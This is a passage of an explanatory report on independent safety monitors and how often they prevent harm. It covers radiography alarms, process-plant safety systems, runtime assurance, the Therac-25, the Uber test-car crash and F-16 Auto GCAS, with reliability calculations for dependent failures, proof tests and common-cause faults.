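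A much worse alarm could leave nearly the same record. If it worked only 500 times out of 1,000, and companies reported every failure but only one in 10 successes, the files would contain 500 failures and 50 successes, or one success in every 11 reports. The Idaho files, with one late success among 12 missed surveys, are compatible with either alarm. Choosing between them requires knowing how often successes go unreported, and nobody has recorded that.

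Failures go unreported too. In one of the 19 accidents, a radiographer and his assistant wrote partly false statements to hide that she had been working alone. In another, a radiographer found his pocket dosimeter off scale, assumed that it had drifted or been knocked, reset it and made seven more exposures. He told his company several hours later. If many failures are never reported, the alarm's true success rate is lower than an estimate that corrects only for unreported successes.

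The files are better evidence of how alarms fail. A single well-documented case can reveal a weakness that other companies may share, though it can't show how common the weakness is.

### Two alarms and a test of the speaker

NRC (1998) described such a case in Information Notice 98-16. Two radiographers began their shift by pressing the test buttons on their alarm ratemeters, and both alarms beeped. The men also wore film badges and pocket dosimeters and had survey meters.

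After one exposure, the radiographers got distracted and walked up to the equipment without reading their meters. They set up the next shot, went back to crank the source out, and found that it was already out. They retracted it and found their pocket dosimeters off scale, though neither alarm had sounded.

The company's radiation safety officer then tested every alarm the company owned. They all beeped when he pressed the buttons. But when he exposed them to more than 500 milliroentgens per hour in a permanent radiography room, three stayed silent, including the two that the radiographers had worn. The manufacturer found dead or weak batteries in all three.

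Pressing the alarm's test button was supposed to produce a beep, which showed that the speaker worked, and a red light, which showed that the battery could power the detector. The manufacturer's manual said not to use the alarm if either signal was missing. The company's instructions left out the light, so its radiographers could do the daily test as instructed and still go to work with an alarm that could not detect radiation. One of the two radiographers received about 2.5 rem and the other less than 0.3 rem.

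The men skipped the survey because they were distracted, which had nothing to do with the state of the alarms' batteries, so the survey and the alarms seem to have failed for unrelated reasons. But the two alarms failed for the same reason, since both had passed the same incomplete test, so wearing a second one gave the crew little extra protection.

The daily test would have caught the problem if the company had copied the manual correctly, which is a cheap repair. Many other failures have less to do with the device. In the four accidents from late 1998 that NRC described in its 1999 notice, five people received doses and no alarm warned any of them. The pair at the Montana refinery had one alarm switched off and another that did not sound. The other three people were not wearing one:

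- In Indiana, a radiographer walked into the controlled area by mistake during a shot. He had no survey meter either, and his right hand received an estimated 7 rem.
- In Oklahoma, an assistant crawled into a large pipe to move the equipment while the source was still out. She had not surveyed first, and received about 11 rem.
- In Texas, a trainee thought that the day's work was over and put his belt in his truck with the alarm on it. His partner then asked for two more shots. The trainee forgot to retract the source after the first and handled the end of the tube while setting up the second. His index finger received between 3,000 and 5,000 rem.

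A more reliable device could have warned at most one of these five people, the man in Montana whose alarm was on but silent. In the British cases of the flat survey meter battery and the dropped source, too, alarms were available but the people exposed were not wearing them.

### Three events in 2025

Recent reports contain the same mixture. In all three events in this table, someone worked beside an iridium-192 source that should have been back in the camera.

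| | Orla, Texas | Burr Ridge, Illinois | Great Falls, Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 1 | November 24 | December 18 |
| Source | 58 curies | 37 curies | 64 curies |
| Alarm | Trainer's alarm sounded | Trainee wore none | Crew of three heard none |
| Discovery | Alarm | Trainee checked the camera | Assistant reached for the lock |
| Time near the source | About 3 minutes | 5 to 7 seconds holding the tube | About 5 minutes |
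| Final dose figures | 1.07 rem to the body, 2.85 rem to the skin | 49 rem to the hand (company's estimate) | 1.34, 1.07 and 0.14 rem on the badges |

NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 01, 2025* (2025) describes how, at Orla, the trainer went to look at the digital image of a weld while the trainee went to set up the next shot. The trainee took down the collimator, which still had the source inside, and put it on the ground. He had begun to remove the imaging panel when the trainer walked up and the trainer's alarm went off. They went to the crank and retracted the source.

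The trainer's alarm clearly helped, because the trainee might otherwise have stayed much longer. The report does not explain why the trainee's own alarm did not warn him, though it worked properly when tested afterwards. His final body dose, received over about three minutes, corresponds to an average of 21 rem per hour, more than 40 times the alarm level. Unless those figures are badly wrong, a working alarm on his belt should have sounded throughout.

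In all three successes, including those at the British power station and the IAEA construction base, the alarm that warned the people beside the source did not depend on their own preparations.

The Orla event also shows how a success can disappear from the statistics. The first calculations put the dose to the trainee's knee between 0.5 and 7.8 rem. The company then filmed a re-enactment, measured the distances and arrived at the lower figures in the table. No dose exceeded a limit, and on May 15 Texas retracted the report. The report is still online, marked as retracted, but anyone counting confirmed overexposures would leave the event out.

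The trainee in Illinois had no alarm, so his case counts as neither a success nor a failure for alarms. He made ten more exposures and worked the next day before reporting what had happened. State staff first estimated his hand dose at 50 to 250 rem, above both later estimates.

It is unclear whether an alarm would have helped the trainee, because the dose rate in NRC's account is doubtful. The account says the state used a rate of 0.31 roentgens per hour at his body, 14 inches from the shielded source. That is below the alarm level of 0.5, so an alarm on his belt might not have sounded. But the account also describes the collimator as four half-value layers of tungsten, which together would cut the radiation to a sixteenth. For a 37-curie source, that leaves about 7.6 roentgens per hour at 14 inches, some 15 times the alarm level. The second figure seems more plausible, because it follows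 from the strength of the source and the stated shielding. If it is right, an alarm would have sounded before he picked up the tube.

For Great Falls, the highest badge reading and the estimated time of five minutes give an average dose rate:

1.339 rem ÷ (5/60 hour) ≈ 16 rem per hour

The average dose rate was about 32 times the alarm level of 0.5 rem per hour at this radiographer's badge, about 26 times at the assistant's, and about three times at the third worker's.

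The five minutes are an estimate, but an error there could not explain the silence. At the alarm level, the first radiographer would have needed 2.7 hours near the source to receive the same dose. The third worker would have needed only 16 minutes, so his result is less certain. A badge can also include dose from earlier jobs, but the pocket dosimeters support the badge readings. The third worker's pocket dosimeter read 0.130 rem and his badge 0.136. The other two dosimeters went off scale, which normally means more than 0.2 rem. Even 0.2 rem in five minutes is nearly five times the alarm level.

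At least two of the crew were therefore in a radiation field that should have set off a working alarm. Their alarms may have been off, faulty, left behind or too quiet. Three alarms are very unlikely to have developed separate faults on the same morning, so a shared cause is more likely, such as a noisy site or a habit of not switching the alarms on. NRC's summary mentions several possible causes without naming them. The company promised to retrain the crew in field set-up, safety, monitoring and communication, and to brief its other radiographers.

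The three events are too few to support a success rate, and they are not entirely separate, because Mistras Group employed both the Illinois and Montana crews.

### What the national figures count

NRC's *Review of Overexposure Events* covers fiscal years 2002 to 2005, more than a decade after alarms became compulsory. It found 56 overexposures among 2,038 reported events of all kinds. Radiography accounted for 36, about nine a year. In 33 of these, a worker received a whole-body dose, which is the usual pattern. Of those doses, 27 were 10 rem or less, but the highest was 152 rem.

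NRC staff attributed 45 of the 56 overexposures to human error, 27 to inattention and 18 to people not following a procedure. They recommended no change to the rules because overexposures were rare and most of the errors were hard to foresee. Their review doesn't mention alarms. For each of the 36 radiography cases, the staff could have checked whether the worker was wearing an alarm and whether it sounded, which would have shown whether inattentive workers also lacked a working alarm.

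The review's argument that overexposures are rare also uses the wrong denominator for judging an alarm, because it compares them with the number of monitored workers and licensed companies. Most of those workers may never have approached an exposed source by mistake, so their years without an overexposure are not evidence of how well the alarm works when somebody does.

The latest annual figures are even less informative on this point. NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, published in June 2026, lists the nine most serious events of fiscal year 2025, none of which was a radiography overexposure. In the only radiography event, a camera with a 74-curie source disappeared while a radiographer stayed overnight at a hotel in North Carolina. The year before, NRC listed eight events, seven of them medical.

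Only six of the 56 overexposures in the earlier review were severe enough for this list, and none of those six happened in 2005. A year with no radiography overexposure on the list can therefore still include several that broke a legal limit. The Illinois and Great Falls events happened in the next fiscal year, and the doses finally reported for them were within the limits.

Cases can also reach the list late. A medical exposure from May 2023 was in the NRC's database, but no one flagged it as a possible case until July 2025. The agency has since arranged more frequent reviews.

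The database is the fullest American record. NRC says it holds more than 25,000 reports going back to 1990. According to NRC's *Nuclear Material Events Database* page, only regulators and other authorized users have access to the data, while the public gets annual summaries. The categories, such as overexposure, lost material or faulty equipment, follow the reporting rules, and none separates alarms that worked from alarms that didn't. When the laboratory in Idaho reviewed records to find out how many medical events came from poor staff training, it concluded that the records lacked the necessary detail. A search for alarm performance might well have the same problem.

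### How to measure the success rate

Calculating the alarm's true success rate requires counting every case in which a worker approached an exposed source that the survey missed, whatever dose the worker received. The rate is the share of those cases in which the alarm warned the worker in time.

For each occasion, an investigator would need to know whether the worker was wearing the alarm, whether it was switched on, whether it sounded, and whether the worker heard it and moved away. These questions need separate answers because each failure calls for a different fix. Reece and colleagues drafted a two-page form for accident investigators, but its only questions on this subject are whether alarms or warnings existed and whether the crew used alarm ratemeters. The answers would not distinguish an alarm that went unheard next to a compressor from one with a dead battery.

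An accident form would also miss the cases where the alarm worked. Companies could collect some of these by recording every unexpected alarm, since the rules already require emergency steps when one sounds. A better method would be to give a random sample of crews a small recorder that logs the dose rate at the worker's body, and to compare its log with one from the alarm. The recorder would show when workers approached an exposed source and nobody noticed or reported it. Workers would have to carry it separately from the alarm, because if they left both in the truck on the same belt, neither would record their exposure. Crews who knew about the recorder might also be more careful than usual, which would make the alarm look more effective than it is.

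Even if the alarm worked every time, such a study would need about 60 missed surveys to show with 95 percent confidence that the alarm fails less than 5 percent of the time. The Idaho researchers had 12, and the files for six of those contained nothing about the alarm.

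## How are monitors built into automated machines, and what have they prevented?

Engineers can wire an automated machine's monitor directly to a brake, a valve or a power switch, so that it can end the danger as well as detect it. A radiographer's alarm, by contrast, helps only if someone wears it, hears it and steps back. One automatic system of this kind, in the F-16 fighter, has saved at least 13 pilots. In two other cases, involving a radiotherapy machine and a self-driving test car, engineers left out or switched off protection that would probably have prevented deaths.

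### A complicated controller and a simple monitor

Machines that can cause serious harm often have two control systems. One runs the machine and tends to be complicated because it has to handle many situations well. The other monitors a physical quantity, such as level, pressure or distance, and intervenes only when that quantity crosses a limit, forcing the machine into a safe state.

Chemical plants and refineries often have a separate monitor called a *safety instrumented system*. When a pump fills a tank with solvent, for example, the ordinary control system reads a level gauge and adjusts the pump. The safety system has its own sensor higher up the tank, a small dedicated computer or relay circuit, and its own shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. If the liquid reaches the upper sensor, the valve closes, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. If that sensor doesn't work, the tank can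 overflow, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, treats the sensor, the logic and the valve as a single safety function, since a perfect sensor is useless if the valve sticks. The standard grades each function by how often it may fail when needed. It also calls for each function to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a fault in them can't disable it.

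A plant can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its monitor needs something safe to do next. Designers of aircraft and robots call their version *runtime assurance*, and a standard called ASTM F3269 describes how to apply it to aircraft whose software is too complex to verify in the usual ways. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts:

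- a complex controller that does the work, which can be a neural network, elaborate software or a human pilot
- a monitor that looks for imminent violations of a safety limit
- a backup controller that continuously computes a safe response
- decision logic that switches between the two controllers

Engineers verify the backup controller and the switching logic. They don't have to verify the complex controller, which is the attraction of the design.

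*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a monitor that switches between a complex controller and a backup controller. Before each time step, the monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the "safe set", the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller's command replaces it.

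The safe set should contain only states from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe, so its limit depends on what the backup can do. It has to leave out some states in which nothing bad is happening yet. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second hasn't hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time.

If engineers can prove that the backup controller works within a small region but not beyond it, the monitor will often take over from a main controller that was doing nothing wrong. To address this problem in mobile robots that follow a path, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used several backup controllers and calculated the safe region for the current situation while the robot was running. Their system kept the robot safe when they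 injected faults and when the main controller had been trained by imitation learning. The main alternative to Simplex is a safety filter, which adjusts the controller's commands instead of replacing them. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can make the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance by having a monitor check its commands while the machine runs. They proved that this arrangement is safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the check itself, including its model of how the aircraft moves.

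### Why the monitor gets its own parts

A monitor needs its own sensor because a stuck gauge would otherwise give the controller and the monitor the same wrong reading. A second copy of the same sensor helps only against faults that affect one copy at a time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn from data, where identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

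A monitor with its own logic and power supply keeps working when the main computer crashes or loses electricity. Plant designers often also use power or air pressure to hold the shut-off valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if either is lost. A radiographer's alarm, by contrast, goes silent when its battery dies.

The monitor should also be simpler than the system it checks, because engineers can test a simple device much more thoroughly. A circuit that compares one level with one limit has few ways to fail, whereas nobody can test a self-driving car in every situation it might meet. But a simple rule can't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, so it will sometimes stop the machine unnecessarily.

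A monitor needs authority to act without the operator's consent because, when it has to step in, the operator is wrong or absent. Software that has mistaken a pedestrian for a parked car won't authorise braking, and an unconscious pilot can't press a button. But a false alarm from a monitor with this authority can be dangerous as well as annoying, since it can brake a car hard in front of a lorry.

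Finally, the monitor needs a safe state to force the machine into. For the solvent tank, this means closing the inlet, and for a radiotherapy machine, it means switching off the beam. A stationary car is usually safe, though not on a railway crossing. A fighter jet has no stationary safe state, so its monitor has to fly a manoeuvre.

### How half a second or a wrong limit defeats the design

A monitor can follow all these rules and still act too late. Take a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph), with a monitor that needs 0.5 seconds to react and brakes that slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second. It covers some distance before the brakes act and more while they are working:

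stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 10 × 0.5 + 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres

The monitor must therefore trigger at least 17.5 metres from an obstacle. If engineers set the limit at exactly that distance, small changes are enough to defeat it:

| Change | Stopping distance | Speed at an obstacle 17.5 m away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 m | 0 |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 22.5 m | 6.3 m/s |
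| Wet road halves the braking | 30 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Vehicle travels at 15 m/s | 35.6 m | 12 m/s |
| Reaction takes 1.75 seconds | 30 m | 10 m/s, with no braking at all |

The reaction time has to include every delay, such as the interval between sensor readings, any pause to confirm that the obstacle is real, and the time the brakes take to build up force. At this speed, the machine travels another metre for each extra tenth of a second.

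A wrong limit can cause the same collision as a slow monitor. If an engineer forgets the reaction time and sets the trigger at 12.5 metres, the braking distance alone, the vehicle covers 5 metres before the brakes act. It then hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, the same speed as with a monitor that takes a full second to react. Tests of the sensor, the computer and the brakes would not reveal the fault, because only the trigger distance is wrong. A 50-metre trigger would prevent this collision, but the vehicle would also stop for objects that were never in its way.

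### The Therac-25 and the interlocks it lacked

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. Hospitals installed 11, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these events from lawsuits and government records.

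The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had a computer mainly for convenience. In that machine, independent circuits monitored the scanning that spreads the electron beam over the treatment area, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe settings. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

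On March 21, 1986, a technician at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then corrected the letter and started the treatment. She typed fast enough to trigger a bug. One part of the program had already finished reading the prescription, so it kept the X-ray settings, while another part positioned the machine's hardware for electrons. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software had no check for such a mismatch.

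The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen showed that 6 of 202 units of dose had been delivered, so the technician pressed a key to continue, which was normal on a machine that often paused for minor reasons. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the beam hit him again. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second (for electrons, a rad is about the same as a rem). He died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same error at the same hospital gave another man a fatal overdose.

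The Therac-25 had radiation sensors and an interlock that shut off the beam. The sensors probably gave a low reading during the overdose because the radiation had overwhelmed them. An AECL engineer said that a frying sound heard by the second patient came from the sensors saturating. A monitor's sensors have to work in dangerous conditions as well as normal ones, and these apparently didn't. The interlock stopped the beam after 0.3 seconds, but the patient had already received the overdose.

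After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, tried to find out whether the Therac-20 had the same problem. He had noticed that fuses and breakers on his machine tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then not at all for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses because of the same bug as in the Therac-25. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

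This is unusually good evidence for an independent monitor, because the same fault occurred with and without one. The comparison is imperfect because the two machines differed in other ways and nobody counted how often the fault occurred on each. But Borger could trigger the bug on a working machine and see what the circuits did.

Like the unreported successes of radiography alarms, the interlock's successes went unrecognized. The hospital had seen blown fuses since it acquired the machine, but they looked like an electrical fault. Because no patient was hurt, nobody had much reason to suspect the software. AECL reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. The older machine's clean record had depended on both its software and its interlocks, but AECL carried over only the software. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property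 of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

In November 1985, after the second of the six overdoses, Canadian regulators asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks. AECL had blamed that accident on a faulty switch, changed the switch, and told customers that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, hospital staff did not believe the machine could have overdosed her, partly because of that claim.

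In 1987 AECL recalled the Therac-25 and announced changes, including a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner point out that the circuit protects against many hardware failures and software errors, including undiscovered ones. It also solves the timing problem, because one pulse delivers far less radiation than 0.3 seconds of pulses. The lesson has only partly lasted, since software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have, as Leveson says in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective.

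### The Uber test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was the operator, and its monitor was an Uber employee who sat in the driver's seat to watch it and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it often treated her as standing still. At other times it predicted that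 she would continue along the next lane. It was not programmed to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second. Uber had added this pause, called *action suppression*, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During the pause, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the employee could take over, but she got no alert that the pause had begun.

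If the danger remained after the pause, the car would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that could prevent the crash. If it couldn't, the software was supposed to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause was a bad idea, but removing it would not have prevented the collision. The car was doing about 43 mph when the software detected the emergency. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, and the woman was only about 22 metres away. Immediate braking at full permitted force could have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Even without the pause, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph.

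The software's late recognition was therefore the bigger problem. Emergency braking could not make up for it because it relied on the same perception software that kept relabelling the woman.

The Volvo had a separate, factory-installed collision-avoidance system that used its own radar and camera and could brake for pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

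Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, a warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could miss her without stopping completely because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

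These results may make the system look somewhat better than it is. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could brake for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, got a similar result on a test track with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

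Uber was also able to fix the problems that had led it to switch off the factory system. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and the factory system now stayed on. Uber had also removed the one-second pause, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.

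Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause. But at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence of how many there would have been at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

With the factory system off and Uber's own hard braking suppressed, the employee was the only backstop. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars the previous autumn.

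### The F-16's ground collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They can pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths in US Air Force statistics.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system combines a digital map of the terrain with the aircraft's position and velocity to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the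 system.

Avoiding needless interventions is especially hard in a fighter, because its pilots dive towards the ground and fly close to it on purpose. A monitor that took over at a fixed height would interfere constantly. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force requires the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The system therefore waits until the last instant when its own manoeuvre can still prevent the collision.

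That instant depends on the jet's speed and dive angle. A jet diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres per second (560 mph) loses about 750 metres of height during a 5 g pull-out, if its speed stays constant. It loses another 217 metres for every second it spends rolling upright first. In a 30-degree dive, the pull-out takes only about 210 metres. As with the braking car, doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Auto GCAS therefore has to keep recalculating its limit as the aircraft moves, unlike a radiography alarm, which has one trigger level for every job.

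The heights reported from actual saves are similar. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over the same Nevada training range, one in January and one in July. The system took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives, which seems fair, since they were unconscious when it started to pull up.

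The latest published count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Lockheed Martin's chief executive in Israel gave it on December 2, 2026, when announcing a contract to install the system on Israeli jets, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. One of the jets presumably had two people on board, which would explain the extra pilot. Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same totals but still refers to 2020 as the future, so the count may omit recent saves. An older page, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

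The evidence for automatic recovery systems in aircraft is much better than the evidence for the radiography alarm, because an unconscious pilot's own check has certainly failed and a save is hard to overlook. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and the aircraft's display recorded the dive, the automatic roll and the moment he woke up and pulled harder on the stick.

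The count leaves out any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, so it still isn't a success rate. It also leaves out any times the system took over when it shouldn't have. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but gives no count of failures to support the figure. The F-35 programme's figure of more than 26 ground collisions prevented over that fleet's life is a forecast.

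Other air forces nevertheless want Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is adding it to two of its jet types. Taiwan has been trying to get it since a 2018 crash, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and the system needs digital ones. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out at 20,000 feet. His wingman, who was also an independent monitor but could not take the controls, woke him with repeated radio calls, but only after the jet had fallen to 6,000 feet.

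Auto GCAS breaks some of the design rules that plant engineers follow. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes it as a software update, and it relies on equipment the F-16 already carries, so it is independent of the pilot but not of the aircraft. This is usually good enough, because whatever makes a pilot pass out doesn't affect the computers.

Captain Hsin Po-yi's F-16V crashed into the sea off Taiwan on January 6, 2026, without the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) installed, but the system might not have saved him. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming the crash on the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed. The air force later said that a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to the Taipei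 Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). If the mission computer did fail, the same fault that caused the crash could also have disabled Auto GCAS, had it been installed.

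## How much protection is left when the check and the monitor can fail together?

Suppose an operator's self-check misses one demand in 100 and an independent monitor misses one in 50. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss on 2 demands in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the monitor still misses just one in 50 of the demands that the self-check has already missed. If so, an ordinary check and a mediocre monitor make an excellent pair, together missing only one demand in 5,000. In the worst case, the monitor misses every demand that the self-check misses, and the joint miss rate is one in 100, the same as with no monitor.

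### Dependence between people

Analysts of nuclear plants usually estimate this effect with THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final version 1983) sets out five levels of dependence between one task and the next. The equations for these levels give the chance of failing the second task after failing the first, where k is the chance of failing the second task when the two are independent. The last two columns apply the equations to the monitor that misses one demand in 50.

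| Dependence | Equation | Conditional miss probability | Both miss, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.02 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.069 | 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.16 | 16 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.51 | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Each equation is a weighted average of k and certain failure. At moderate dependence, certain failure gets a weight of one seventh, which raises the joint rate eightfold. Because of that weight, a better monitor hardly helps. If a company bought one that was ten times as reliable, with k at 0.002, the conditional miss probability would fall only from 0.16 to about 0.145. The company would do better to find out why the two safeguards fail together.

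Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. In their 1980 abstract, Swain and Guttmann claimed only that the probabilities would be good enough to compare arrangements within a plant and to make "gross comparisons among plants". The eightfold increase therefore suggests the problem could be large, but nobody has measured it.

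Yang and Park tried to measure dependence with students starting up a simulated reactor. They counted how often a student who failed at one step also failed at a later one. For the eight pairs of steps they list, the weight on certain failure was between 20 and 100 percent, compared with THERP's 14 percent for moderate dependence.

These estimates are very rough. Each is based on only one or two students who failed at both steps, out of 12 to 16. Two pairs had estimates of 100 percent, one of them because of a single student. All eight pairs include at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have had a weight of zero. Yang and Park also assumed that an undisturbed student fails at a step once in 1,000 tries, although a third of the students failed at one of the steps. Using one third as the normal error rate instead lowers one of the estimates from 53 percent to 30. The right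 figure may lie in between, since some of those students may have failed because of an earlier mistake.

Swain and Guttmann wrote their equations for human tasks, so the equations suit an alarm that a worker has to remember to switch on better than one bolted to a wall.

### Hidden faults and proof tests

A monitor that rarely has to act can break without anyone noticing, and it then stays broken until the next proof test. Suppose that hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and that technicians test the monitor every T years. The chance of a fault during one interval is about λT, as long as that number is small. The fault can begin at any point in the interval, so on average the monitor is dead for half of it. A demand that arrives at a random moment therefore finds the monitor dead with probability

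λT × ½ = λT/2

A monitor that develops a hidden fault once in 25 years on average and is tested yearly has a miss probability of 0.04 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.02, or one in 50. Monthly tests would reduce this to one in 600.

This assumes that the test reveals every fault. If the monthly test reveals 90 percent of faults and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the monitor after ten years, the miss probability is

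(0.9 × 0.04 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.04 × 10 ÷ 2) = 0.0015 + 0.02 = 0.0215

That is slightly worse than with a complete test once a year. The radiographers whose alarms stayed silent in 1998 had relied on this kind of incomplete test.

The formula also assumes that technicians repair a fault as soon as a test reveals it and that they leave the monitor working after each test. If they accidentally leave it disabled after a fraction h of the tests, the miss probability becomes roughly λT/2 + h. More frequent testing reduces the first term but not the second. If technicians tested monthly and left the monitor disabled after one test in 20, nearly all the misses would come from that mistake.

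### Why a second identical monitor soon stops helping

An obvious remedy for an unreliable monitor is to add another one. If both miss one demand in 50 and their faults are unrelated, they miss together on 4 demands in 10,000. But some causes disable both at once, such as a bad batch of batteries or a mistake in the test instructions. Engineers allow for this with the *beta factor*, β, the share of a device's failures that also take out its twin. For two devices that each miss with probability p,

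P(both miss) ≈ [(1 − β) × p]² + β × p

The squared term covers separate faults that happen to coincide, and the other term covers shared causes. With p at 0.02 and an invented β of 10 percent, the number of misses per 10,000 demands falls like this:

| Identical monitors | No shared causes | β = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 20 |

A second monitor is well worth having, but a third prevents only 3 more misses and a fourth makes no visible difference, because 20 of the misses come from causes that disable every copy. Halving β would reduce misses with two monitors from 23 to 14, a larger reduction than any number of extra copies could achieve.

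In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends preventing failures of this kind through different technology, separate power and other utilities, physical separation, and separate maintenance and test procedures. Maintenance and test procedures are easy to overlook because people tend to look for shared causes inside the equipment.

### Buncefield

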